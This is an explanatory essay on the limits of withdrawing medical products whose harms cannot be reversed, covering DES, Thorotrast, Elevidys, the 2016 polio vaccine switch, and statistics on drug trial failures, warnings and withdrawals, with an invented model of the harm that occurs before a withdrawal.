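Exposure to a tablet such as alosetron ends soon after patients stop taking it, although damage can remain, as heart-valve damage from fenfluramine sometimes did. The effects of four other products were harder to reverse. Diethylstilbestrol caused cancers that appeared long after the drug had left the body. Thorotrast stayed in the body for life. Doctors cannot remove a gene therapy after infusing it, and the live polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to people who never received it.

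### Diethylstilbestrol and the daughters of the women who took it

From 1938, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. An estimated 2–4 million pregnant women took it or a similar drug, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, a report on one patient with the cancer that DES can cause.

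Within three years in the 1960s, doctors at the Vincent Memorial Hospital in Boston diagnosed vaginal cancer in seven women aged 15 to 22. The disease is rare and mostly affects women over 50. Doctors had not diagnosed it in women so young before, according to *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer*. Most of the seven had clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a type that starts in gland cells.

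Arthur Herbst and two colleagues looked for the cause with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. They added an eighth patient from another hospital and matched each of the eight with four healthy women born at about the same time and place. In 1971 they reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES early in pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in the comparison group had.

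Chance is a very poor explanation for that result. In seven of the matched groups of five women, exactly one woman's mother had taken DES. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, that woman would be the patient one time in five. The probability that she would be the patient in all seven groups is (1/5)⁷, or about one in 78,000.

Later estimates put the risk at about one in 750 exposed daughters. A doctor who had prescribed DES to 100 pregnant women would probably never have heard of a case, and few doctors would think to report a drug that a patient's mother had taken 20 years earlier. Doctors discovered the link because the cancer was rare, cases clustered at one hospital, and they asked about the mothers' pregnancies.

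Most patients were between 14 and 22 at diagnosis, but a review of 420 cases found a second, smaller peak at 42, according to *Cancer of the vagina* (2021). *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born between 1947 and 1971, when DES was in common use, with women born earlier. It found higher rates of the cancer in the later group, even though only a few per cent of those women had mothers who took the drug.

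In 1971 the FDA told doctors to stop giving DES to pregnant women, though some other countries allowed it into the 1980s. Stopping the supply could not reverse the harm to daughters already exposed in the womb. Thalidomide's injuries were visible at birth, but a girl born in 1971 after exposure to DES faced her highest risk of cancer between 1985 and 1993, and a second peak in risk in 2013. Doctors could only examine the daughters regularly and try to find cancers early. The American Cancer Society still advises yearly tests for these women, according to *Screening for Cervical Cancer*.

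### Thorotrast, which stayed in the body

Thorotrast was a liquid suspension of thorium dioxide, a radioactive compound that shows up well on X-rays. From about 1930 doctors injected it to make blood vessels visible. Guimaraes, Lamerton and Christensen (1955), in *The Late Effects of Thorotrast Administration*, explained that scavenging cells take up the particles, which collect mainly in the liver, spleen, bone marrow and lymph nodes. A single injection irradiated the patient's liver for life, because the body excretes very little of the material and thorium takes about 14 billion years to lose half its radioactivity.

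Most of the deaths from Thorotrast were still to come when Guimaraes and his colleagues described its use as past. In Britain, the confirmed deaths from angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the liver's blood vessels, came 28 to 35 years after patients were injected with Thorotrast for a scan, according to *Angiosarcoma of the liver*.

The German Thorotrast Study followed about 2,300 patients who had received the imaging agent and about 1,900 similar patients who had not. It recorded more than 400 liver cancers in the first group and three in the second. *Estimating the Risk for Secondary Cancer After Targeted α-Therapy* combines studies of 5,870 Thorotrast patients, who had 1,071 more cancers of all kinds than expected, or about 18 additional cancers for every 100 patients.

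Withdrawing Thorotrast stopped its supply but did not end exposure for patients who had already received it, and it could not repair the damage the radiation was still causing. These patients were also hard to trace. Fourteen people in the British survey died of tumours that began in the liver, but only two of their death certificates mentioned Thorotrast. The researchers had left another man out of the survey because his medical records did not say he had received it. He died of angiosarcoma 30 years after his scan.

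### Elevidys and the pause of July 2025

Gene therapies, unlike Thorotrast, are often meant to stay in the body. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which muscles waste away because they lack a working form of the protein dystrophin. It uses a modified virus to carry a gene for a shortened version of the protein into muscle cells. After the single infusion, doctors cannot retrieve the virus or switch off the gene.

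The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, announced in March 2025 that a patient had died of acute liver failure, and it announced a second such death in June. Both were young people who could no longer walk, and the company stopped supplying the treatment to such patients. News of a third death emerged in July. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* (2025) described the patient as a 51-year-old man with a different muscle disease, who was in a trial of another Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus.

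On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused. Becker's Hospital Review's *Sarepta reverses course, halts gene therapy shipments following FDA request* (2025) reported that three days later the company agreed to pause shipments from 22 July. About a week later, with the FDA's agreement, Sarepta resumed supplying patients who can walk. In November the FDA limited the approval to those patients and required a boxed warning about liver failure.

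The pause protected patients waiting for treatment, but it could not help the more than 900 people who had already received it (CGTLive, 2025). Doctors could only monitor them for liver damage and treat it if it appeared. Two deaths among 900 patients is about one in 450, and the risk must have been higher among those who could not walk, since both deaths were in that group.

Withdrawing Elevidys can stop its supply but cannot end exposure in patients already treated. This permanence has an advantage, because a treatment that doctors could easily remove would probably not give a child with Duchenne years of benefit from one infusion. But it also means that a family has to accept the risks all at once and cannot try the treatment for a month and then stop.

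### A vaccine that can spread

Poliovirus infects the gut and occasionally reaches the nervous system, where it can cause permanent paralysis. Albert Sabin's oral vaccine contains weakened live viruses that multiply in a child's gut and produce immunity there. This immunity limits later infections and makes the child less likely to pass the virus on. The injected vaccine, which contains killed virus, protects the child from paralysis but does much less to stop poliovirus from multiplying in the gut.

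The live vaccine virus stays weak because of a few mutations, which it can lose within weeks through errors in copying its genes. Sometimes this happens inside a vaccinated child, who then becomes paralysed. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* puts that risk at one or two per million people vaccinated.

The altered virus can also spread from child to child. It soon dies out where most children are immune, but where many are not, it keeps changing until it spreads and paralyses much as wild polio does. Specialists call this form circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. An outbreak of it begins about once for every 500 million people vaccinated. Laboratories can estimate how long a virus has been spreading because about 1% of the genetic letters in one stretch of its genes change each year.

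A live vaccine can reach new people after its makers stop supplying it. So can the published weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can copy them.

### The switch of April 2016

Poliovirus has three types, and until 2016 the routine vaccine contained all three. Doctors recorded the last naturally occurring case of wild type 2 polio in 1999, and an international commission certified its eradication in 2015. By then the type 2 part of the vaccine was the main source of type 2 paralysis. It caused more than 90% of the cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks and directly paralysed about 200 more people a year, according to *OPV Cessation* by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI).

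No country could solve this just by stopping its own use of the old vaccine, because type 2 virus could arrive from a neighbour that still used it. So over two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced it with one containing only types 1 and 3. They were supposed to destroy their remaining stocks of the old vaccine and give children at least one dose of the injected vaccine, which covers all three types.

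The planners knew that children born after the switch would have no gut immunity to type 2. Health workers had to stop any type 2 virus still spreading within the first two or three years, while most older children remained immune. According to Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020) in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, outbreaks were forecast to fall towards zero four years after the switch, assuming health workers controlled each one quickly.

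The table combines figures from Rotary's *Polio Position 07 October 2025* (2025), WHO (2025) and WHO (2026).

| Year | People paralysed by circulating vaccine-derived type 2 virus |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 |
| 2017 | 96 |
| 2018 | 71 |
| 2019 | 366 |
| 2020 | 1,079 |
| 2021 | 671 |
| 2022 | 687 |
| 2023 | 396 |
| 2024 | 448 |
| 2025 | 228 |
| 2026, to 11 August | 80 |

The total is about 4,100 paralysis cases. Type 2 poliovirus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so these cases imply roughly eight million infections.

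The low figure for 2026 is weak evidence of a decline, because many cases are counted late in the year or after it ends. By mid-August 2025, WHO had counted 111 cases of vaccine-derived polio of all three types, and the total for that year later reached 246. The count by mid-August 2026 was 112.

### Why the outbreaks continued

GPEI asked two outside polio specialists, Molodecky and Sutter, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024), they concluded that "the switch was a failure". They counted more than 3,300 paralysed children in 43 countries in the eight years after the switch, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries in the six years before. GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks.

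In their view, the main cause was that health workers did not stop the early outbreaks. Type 2 virus was already spreading undetected in several countries at the time of the switch. Pakistan and Syria ended their first outbreaks quickly with large, repeated vaccination campaigns. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not end theirs quickly, and the virus spread to neighbouring countries.

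Many campaigns were too small or too late. In the fourth year after the switch, cases rose from 84 to 544. That year, 42% of the viruses that laboratories detected came from outside the areas of recent campaigns. For 44% of them, the next local campaign began more than three months after the programme's headquarters learned of the virus. Both kinds of vaccine were in short supply, and some countries delayed their response while they waited for a safer one.

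The campaigns also created new outbreaks. To produce gut immunity to type 2, health workers had to use a live type 2 vaccine again. Where they reached too few children, the vaccine virus could spread and regain its ability to cause paralysis. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, scientists identified 26 separate vaccine-derived strains in the eight years after the switch, and 22 of them came from vaccine given inside the country. One strain that arose in Nigeria in 2020 paralysed more than 760 people in 15 countries.

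Leftover stock mattered much less. Large quantities of the old vaccine remained in storage after countries were supposed to have destroyed it, but GPEI (2024), in an annex to the evaluation, attributes only one outbreak to it with certainty. Even recalling every vial would therefore have left most of the problem in place.

Withdrawing the type 2 polio vaccine did not fully achieve any of the three aims of withdrawal. Countries stopped routine supply but had to bring the vaccine back for emergencies. Exposure continued even without new doses, because people infected one another. Paralysis from polio is usually permanent, and many of the people paralyzed had never received the vaccine that started their outbreak.

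*Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* estimates that the switch prevented 150 to 300 cases a year of paralysis caused directly by the vaccine, or 1,200 to 2,400 over eight years. There were 3,300 outbreak cases in that time, but there would have been about 400 if outbreaks had continued at their earlier rate of about 50 cases a year. On these figures, the switch led to about 2,900 additional outbreak cases, more than the number of direct cases it prevented. The comparison is rough, because outbreaks might also have grown without the switch as preventive campaigns became less frequent.

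GPEI acknowledged shortcomings and said immunity in some places had been lower than it had estimated. It also pointed to a fall of about 60% in type 2 cases between 2020 and 2023. It said cases were still declining in 2024, but they rose that year from 396 to 448, then roughly halved in 2025.

### Learning more before the first exposure

When recall is weak, regulators and doctors can ask for more evidence before a product is widely used. The FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends that developers test in animals whether a gene therapy persists. Researchers give the therapy to animals and measure its genetic material in the blood, liver, brain, reproductive organs and other tissues at several points in time. If the amount stays above a set level and does not decline, they check whether the therapy inserts itself into the animal's chromosomes,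 or can lie dormant and become active again. If either is true, the FDA recommends long-term follow-up of every patient in the therapy's trials. If nobody has tested whether a product persists, the developer should assume that it does.

These studies help identify which treatments doctors will be unable to reverse, but they cannot reveal every harm. Elevidys was widely known to be designed for lasting effects, yet patients still died of liver failure after receiving it.

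Acting on evidence about whether DES worked might have prevented more harm than monitoring its side effects. A trial at the University of Chicago in the early 1950s found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but American doctors went on prescribing it until 1971. Researchers needed only a few years to learn that the drug didn't work, but they would have had to follow the patients' daughters for about 20 years to discover the cancers. If regulators had acted on the Chicago result, they would have prevented most of the later exposures without knowing about the cancers.

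Preparations for the 2016 switch were extensive, but some of the evidence behind them was wrong. Planners had set conditions such as high immunity to type 2, enough injected vaccine and no persistent outbreaks. Early reviews found that countries had largely met these conditions, but Molodecky and Sutter later found serious gaps, including low immunity in the places where outbreaks were most likely.

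### Starting small

Investigators can also limit how many people an unexpected harm affects. In early gene therapy trials, they often treat one patient and wait before treating the next.

In a 2006 London trial, investigators gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412, one after another and only minutes apart. All six became critically ill, though they survived. The reaction began within about 90 minutes, so if the investigators had waited a day after the first volunteer, they would probably have harmed only one. European regulators later advised such a gap in first trials of new drugs.

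The precaution takes little effort and works well for harms that appear within hours or weeks. It would not have helped with Thorotrast, because the first patients would have seemed well for decades.

### Following patients for 15 years

Harms that develop slowly require long follow-up. The FDA recommends following patients for 15 years after gene therapies that insert themselves into chromosomes, because they can disrupt a gene or switch on one that causes cancer. Patients in more than one early trial developed leukaemia after receiving cells that researchers had altered with viruses that insert themselves in this way. In 2006, the FDA advised doctors to examine patients every year for five years and then contact them every year for another ten.

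For gene therapies that use the type of virus in Elevidys, which rarely inserts itself into chromosomes, the FDA recommends up to five years of follow-up rather than 15. A cancer that took ten years to develop could therefore appear after the planned follow-up had ended. The guidance is not legally binding, although the FDA can halt a trial if it thinks patients need follow-up that the developer has not planned.

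Follow-up has probably helped later patients more than the patients being followed. By studying where the viruses had inserted themselves in patients' chromosomes, researchers learned how the leukaemias might have started and then designed viruses less likely to switch on nearby genes. Patients who already had altered cells could not exchange them for cells made with the safer viruses, though regular examinations might detect a cancer earlier.

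Keeping in touch with people for 15 years is also hard, because they move house, change doctors or lose interest. According to Pink Sheet's *Shorter Gene Therapy Postmarket Studies ‘On The Table’*, companies' complaints led the FDA to consider more efficient ways of doing these studies. Some savings may be reasonable, but the British Thorotrast deaths came at least 28 years after injection, so even a 15-year study would have missed them.

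### Removing a product everywhere at once

Coordinated removal has the weakest record among these precautions, although the 2016 switch went remarkably smoothly operationally. Sutter, then working for WHO, praised it as a major achievement in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. Several years later, as a co-author of the evaluation, Sutter argued that the switch had to be judged by how many children the virus went on to paralyse.

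GPEI eventually plans to stop using the oral vaccine altogether. Molodecky and Sutter recommend considering a phased withdrawal next time, starting in regions where outbreaks are least likely, such as Europe and the Americas, and ending in Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. A failure in an early region would then serve as a warning to the rest. However, regions still using the vaccine could export its virus to those that have stopped, so the regions that go first would need high immunity.

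They also want GPEI to define failure in advance, review progress every three months and ask a group of critics to prepare an alternative plan. Before any withdrawal, GPEI should show that it can end persistent outbreaks within six months. Their caution is justified, because type 1 virus paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2.

A better vaccine may make the next attempt easier. Since 2021 health workers have given more than 1.2 billion doses of nOPV2, a live type 2 vaccine whose virus is less likely to regain its strength. In February 2026 WHO approved a second full manufacturer, Biological E in India, which expected to make 600 million doses a year, according to GPEI's *Polio News* (2026). The new vaccine reduces but does not eliminate the risk of starting an outbreak, and Molodecky and Sutter found that new strains kept appearing despite its wide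 use.

According to a 2024 estimate, the polio eradication programme would need at least five more years of maximal effort before it could safely stop using the oral vaccine. In about the first seven months of 2026, vaccine-derived polioviruses of all three types paralysed people, and wild type 1 poliovirus caused another 18 cases in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

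## How much of drug safety depends on withdrawal

Most medicines are easier to take back than Thorotrast or a live vaccine. But companies and regulators withdraw only a few per cent of approved drugs, whereas more than 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Those two figures alone would suggest that drug safety depends almost entirely on testing before approval.

### How many drugs fail before approval

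*Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, by Norstella, which sells data to drug companies, gives pass rates for human trials between 2014 and 2023. In phase 1, 47% of drugs passed, followed by 28% of those that entered phase 2 and 55% of those that entered phase 3. Regulators eventually approved 92% of the drugs that companies then submitted for approval. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drugs.

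| Stage | Drugs left |
|---|---|
| Enter phase 1 | 1,000 |
| Enter phase 2 | 470 |
| Enter phase 3 | 132 |
| Company applies for approval | 72 |
| Regulator approves | 67 |

The phase 1 figure is well below the FDA's 70%. According to Norstella, the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to under 40% in the latest three years, partly because companies now use biological markers to drop ineffective drugs sooner. More recently, IQVIA (2026), another data company, described success rates across the industry as steady.

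Academic estimates are similar. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 publications and found that about 91% of drugs entering human trials in the 2000s and 2010s failed, roughly the same share as in the 1960s. Several of these researchers work for groups that campaign against animal testing or for companies that develop alternatives to it, but their estimate is close to Norstella's.

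Most drugs that fail in late-stage trials do so because they don't work well enough. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. Of the 344 that failed, 57% did so for lack of efficacy, 22% for commercial reasons and 17% over safety. A review, *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, puts the share of failures due to safety at 24% for 2013–2015. The share can differ a lot at individual companies. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) mentions an analysis by AstraZeneca in which safety problems accounted for more than half of the projects the company ended.

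If safety concerns account for 17 to 24% of the 933 failures in the table, about 160 to 220 of every 1,000 drugs fail in trials because of harm or the fear of it. The true number may be higher because these percentages come from trials after phase 1, which mainly tests safety.

Regulators then refuse some of the drugs that get through testing. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 applications to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half at the first attempt and a total of 222 by mid-2013. Of the other 80, 43 had safety deficiencies. In 11 of the applications that failed at first, death rates in the trials were higher on the new drug than on the comparison treatment, and the FDA approved none of those drugs during the study.

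Safety was rarely the only problem, however. Of the 80 unapproved drugs, 61 had also failed to show enough benefit, so safety concerns alone stopped at most 19. A first refusal is also often temporary. The 71 drugs that succeeded on a later attempt did so after a median of 435 days, and 37 of them had originally had safety deficiencies, so refusal also pushes companies to collect missing evidence. In 2025 the FDA's drug centre sent 19 refusal letters, covering 18 new drugs, and approved 46 others, according to RAPS.

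### How many approved drugs leave the market

*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) followed the 528 new active substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, companies or regulators had withdrawn 22 of them, or 4.2%. Half of these were withdrawn within about three and a half years of approval. Remoxipride, an antipsychotic that could stop the bone marrow from making blood cells, lasted less than eight months. Salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment linked to cancer, lasted 21 years.

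The Canadian count is slightly high. It includes troglitazone, which Canada approved but which was never sold there because of a price dispute. It also includes two drugs whose main fault was a lack of benefit, and one that regulators rejected because of how its trials were conducted.

| Drugs approved | Number | Withdrawn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | 22 | 4.2% |
| European Union, 1999–2009 | 289 | 16 | 5.5% |
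| United States, 1975–1999 | 548 | 16 | 2.9% |
| United States, 2001–2010 | 222 | 3 | 1.4% |

The differences between these rates may mean little. Three withdrawals among 222 drugs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4%, and the studies followed drugs for different lengths of time.

At the Canadian rate, about three of the 67 approved drugs in the earlier table would later leave the market. At least 50 times as many drugs would already have failed in trials for safety reasons.

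A low rate of withdrawal can mean that approved drugs are safe or that nobody has found their harms. In Canada the share withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% from one five-year period to the next. Yet reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Lexchin suggests that monitoring may have improved while checks before approval became less strict, so that the two changes offset each other. Lexchin had followed the newest drugs for less than four years when the study ended, and some may have left the market since.

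The most recent American count, Bindel and Seifert's *US postmarketed drug removals* (2026), lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026. It doesn't give the total number of drugs on the market, so it provides no withdrawal rate. Bindel and Seifert classify 78 of the 166 as banned by the FDA and 88 as discontinued by their makers, often because better drugs had replaced them. This classification is unreliable, because they count rofecoxib as banned even though Merck stopped selling it voluntarily.

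### Warnings are far more common than withdrawals

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues counted withdrawals over safety, new boxed warnings and safety communications (public notices about a risk) for 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event.

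| Event | Number | Share of events |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | 61 | 50% |
| Safety communication | 59 | 48% |
| Withdrawal | 3 | 2% |

*Postmarketing adverse effects of drugs* (Modest, 2017) identifies the three withdrawn drugs as valdecoxib, a painkiller of the same type as rofecoxib; tegaserod, for bowel disorders; and efalizumab, for psoriasis. The first event of any kind came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Psychiatric drugs had nearly four times the event rate of other drugs, and drugs the FDA approved close to its own deadline had nearly twice the rate.

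*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. The estimate is lower than the 32% figure partly because it leaves out safety communications.

Two recent studies of cancer drugs do not suggest that withdrawal has become common. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 drugs (69%), including ordinary additions to the label's warnings section. Six of the 52 received a new boxed warning, and two left the market over safety. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025) reports new boxed warnings for 14 of 37 drugs.

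### Two readings of the low rate

Taken at face value, these figures show that trials stop dozens of unsafe drugs for every one that a regulator later withdraws. On that reading, most drug safety comes from testing drugs and refusing approval, and withdrawal is a rare last resort.

On the other reading, the number of withdrawals is a poor measure of the value of the power to withdraw. Regulators approve drugs after a few thousand people have taken them because regulators expect to learn more later and can act on what they learn. Without that power, they would have to demand much larger trials or refuse many more drugs. The power to withdraw would then matter even for the 96% of drugs that stay on sale, because it made approving them on limited evidence a reasonable risk.

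Regulators' behaviour gives some support to the second reading. Japan could accept trials with as few as 500 patients because companies had to monitor their drugs after launch. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that the FDA has shifted over the past decade towards evaluating drugs throughout their time on the market, while companies use fast approval routes more, which require fewer and shorter trials. Modest notes that most pivotal trials behind approvals from 2001 to 2010 had fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months at most.

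Tests before approval also miss many of the harms that emerge later. Filipova and colleagues cite a study in which animal experiments had identified only 19% of the serious reactions that doctors discovered after drugs went on sale.

But the FDA does not treat later monitoring as a replacement for basic safety data. Sacks and colleagues found that several applications failed at first partly because their trials had too few patients, or the wrong ones, to measure the risks the FDA expected in ordinary use.

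### A model of harm before withdrawal

A short formula helps to compare the two readings:

harm = N × r × T + L

N is the number of people who take the drug each year, and r is each person's additional risk per year. T is the number of years it takes to detect the harm and end sales, and L is any harm that continues after that.

The invented arthritis tablet has a million users and a yearly risk of liver failure of one in 10,000, so it causes 100 cases a year. It leaves the body quickly, so L is close to zero. Suppose it would stay on sale for 30 years without a withdrawal.

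| | Cases of liver failure | Cases prevented by withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal after one year | 100 | 2,900 |
| Withdrawal after six years | 600 | 2,400 |
| No withdrawal | 3,000 | 0 |

In the study by Onakpoya and colleagues, the median time between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. A withdrawal that slow still prevents four-fifths of the cases. Withdrawing the drug after one year prevents another 500 cases.

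These results depend heavily on how long the tablet would have stayed in use. If a better treatment would have replaced it after ten years anyway, there would be only 1,000 cases even without a withdrawal. Withdrawing the tablet after six years would prevent 400 of them, and withdrawing it after one year would prevent another 500, so speed would matter more than before.

L can be much larger than the rest of the formula when harms take years to appear. Suppose that each year's use of a drug causes 100 cancers, which appear 20 years later. The first appear in year 21, and the regulator ends sales at the end of that year. By then doctors have seen 100 cancers, but the drug has caused 2,000 more that have yet to appear.

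The formula can also overstate the benefit of withdrawal. The risk r should be measured against whatever patients would take instead, which may be harmful too. In the VIGOR trial, patients on naproxen had 16 fewer heart attacks than patients on rofecoxib, but 21 more complicated stomach and bowel events.

Lane (2022), in *How can evidence-based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals?*, describes a study that applied the same reasoning to nine products that companies or regulators withdrew or suspended in the European Union between 2012 and 2016. The researchers used health records from France, Germany and the UK to estimate how many people had taken each product in the year before it was withdrawn or suspended, then multiplied that number by the risk found in published studies. They concluded that ending sales prevented about 3,020 adverse reactions a year, or roughly 340 per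 product.

That total mixes very different reactions, from weight loss to cancer, and the researchers had not yet studied what happened to patients who switched to other drugs. Use of the products did not always fall to zero within a year. One sedative, meprobamate, left the market gradually, and some of the suspended drugs came back. Still, 340 reactions per product per year is more than the 100 cases of liver failure in the invented arthritis tablet example, so the example does not greatly overstate how many people a withdrawal can protect.

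For common harms, by contrast, testing before approval provides nearly all the protection. A drug that injured one user in 100 each year would injure 10,000 of its million users in the first year, over three times as many as the arthritis tablet would harm in 30 years. Withdrawing it after 12 months would be too late to prevent any of those injuries. But a one-year trial with only 300 patients on the drug would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, and if the injury was unusual, the investigators would probably recognise it.

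### How large trials would have to be without withdrawal

If regulators could not withdraw drugs, they would have to find rare harms before approval. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly risk above one in 10,000 would require 30,000 patients to take the drug for a year without a single case of the harm. International guidelines call for 100 patients to have taken a drug for a year.

Even 30,000 patients may not be enough, because a single case of liver failure raises the upper limit on the risk from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company then needs about 47,000 patients to rule out the same rate. If the drug's true risk is one in 50,000, which the regulator might readily accept, there is about a 45% chance of at least one case among 30,000 patients.

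Increases in common diseases are even harder to detect. If a drug raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.1%, it would cause 1,000 more heart attacks a year among a million users, ten times the number of liver failures from the arthritis tablet. A one-year trial would need about 163,000 patients on the drug and as many on a placebo to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase.

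A regulator might settle for a less ambitious aim, such as keeping the greatest plausible harm no higher than it is now. Suppose n patients take a drug for a year in trials and none has a particular reaction. The highest plausible risk is 3/n, so the greatest plausible harm before a withdrawal after T years is N × (3/n) × T. If the drug can never be withdrawn and stays on sale for Y years, the harm from a trial with m patients is N × (3/m) × Y. The two are equal when

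m = n × Y / T

With 1,500 patients, 30 years of sales and a six-year delay, m is 7,500. If the delay were one year, m would be 45,000. The faster a regulator can withdraw drugs, the more additional testing it would take to replace that ability.

The formula treats T as fixed, although regulators usually notice large risks sooner than small ones. A trial of 1,500 patients with no liver failures cannot rule out a risk as high as one in 500. At that risk, the arthritis tablet would cause 2,000 liver failures a year, and doctors would probably raise the alarm within months. Replacing withdrawal with a larger trial would then take far more than 7,500 patients.

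### What larger trials would cost patients

Larger trials would keep useful drugs from patients for longer. Suppose a new heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year among a million users and carries the same risk of liver failure as the arthritis tablet. If a trial large enough to find that risk took three more years, 3,000 people would die whom the drug could have saved.

By finding the liver risk before approval, the larger trial could prevent at most 3,000 liver failures over 30 years if the regulator can never withdraw the heart drug. That maximum falls to 600 if the regulator can withdraw it after six years. Some of these patients would survive liver failure anyway. The power to withdraw therefore strengthens the case for approving the drug early. The regulator should probably keep it on sale even after discovering the risk, since it prevents ten deaths for every liver failure it causes.

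If the arthritis tablet works no better than older painkillers, patients lose almost nothing by waiting three years for it. A regulator could then reasonably demand a much larger trial, even if the drug were easy to withdraw.

A trial of 30,000 patients is impossible for rare diseases. The main trial of Tavneos had 331 patients, and its later safety study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300. A regulator that couldn't withdraw drugs would have to accept great uncertainty about drugs for rare diseases or refuse nearly all of them.

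Each reading is right about different harms. Testing stops most dangerous compounds and is the best protection against harms that are common and appear quickly. But regulators knowingly approve drugs before finding out whether they cause harms that affect fewer than about one patient in 1,000, develop slowly or resemble an ordinary illness. They rely on what they can do after approval to deal with these harms, and the 4% withdrawal rate greatly understates how much such harms matter.

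### How far warnings can replace withdrawal

Withdrawal is one of several actions regulators can take after approving a drug, and Downing and colleagues counted 20 boxed warnings for each withdrawal. A warning can reduce both the number of patients who take the drug (N) and the rate of harm among them (r), because doctors may prescribe it less often and avoid giving it to the patients most at risk.

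Suppose that after six years the arthritis tablet receives a boxed warning that halves the number of liver failures from then on. Over 30 years the tablet would cause 1,800 cases, with 600 before the warning and 1,200 after it. The warning would prevent half as many cases as a withdrawal at that point, but patients who depend on the tablet could keep taking it. If the warning prevented only 5% of later cases, the total would be 2,880, compared with 3,000 if nothing were done.

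Warnings and monitoring have worked for some drugs but not others. A blood test now identifies patients who can take natalizumab at very low risk. But fewer than 5% of troglitazone patients had all the recommended liver tests by their third month on the drug, and adding heart attack information to rofecoxib's label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

Doctors also learn without any official action. Bindel and Seifert found that many drugs disappeared because doctors prescribed them less as better treatments arrived, sometimes amid safety concerns. Such learning limits harm, but it is slow and requires a better drug.

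Warnings are easier to reverse than withdrawals. Four of the 37 targeted cancer drugs later had fewer boxed warnings. A regulator unsure about a risk can therefore warn early and relax the warning if the risk proves smaller than feared.

Warnings often come before a withdrawal rather than replacing it. In Canada, 11 of the 22 withdrawn drugs had already received a serious safety warning, a median of 329 days before they left the market. The possibility of withdrawal can also make restrictions easier to obtain. Alosetron's manufacturer accepted strict limits on who could take the drug as a condition of returning it to the market.

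### Accelerated approval and slow removal

The FDA relies on later withdrawal most openly in accelerated approval, a route for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company can submit evidence that a drug improves a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size that researchers expect to predict whether patients will live longer or feel better, before it has proved those benefits directly. It must then run further trials to confirm the benefits, and if the trials fail, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

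More than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. Mooghali and colleagues traced what happened to the original use of the 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020:

| Outcome for the original use | Drugs |
|---|---|
| Converted to ordinary approval | 33 |
| Withdrawn | 11 |
| Still unresolved at least four years after approval | 8 |

About one in five original uses approved through this route were withdrawn, a much higher share than among drugs in general. Only one of those 11 withdrawals was over safety. Withdrawal on this route mostly removes drugs whose benefit was never confirmed as expected.

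For the other 33, patients got access sooner than they would have through ordinary approval. If the drugs work, that is a large advantage for people with a fatal disease. Mooghali and colleagues caution that many cancer drugs, even after conversion to ordinary approval, still haven't been shown to help patients live longer or better.

Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval also had 2.2 times the rate of safety events after launch that other drugs had. Their smaller trials are a likely reason, but closer monitoring may contribute. The FDA had required safety analyses in the confirmatory studies for 13 of the cancer drugs, and 12 of those had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

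Removal can be very slow when the company resists. The FDA gave Makena, the injection against premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011 and removed it in 2023. For 12 years, pregnant women could receive a drug that nobody had shown to help their babies. In December 2022, Congress simplified the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants one.

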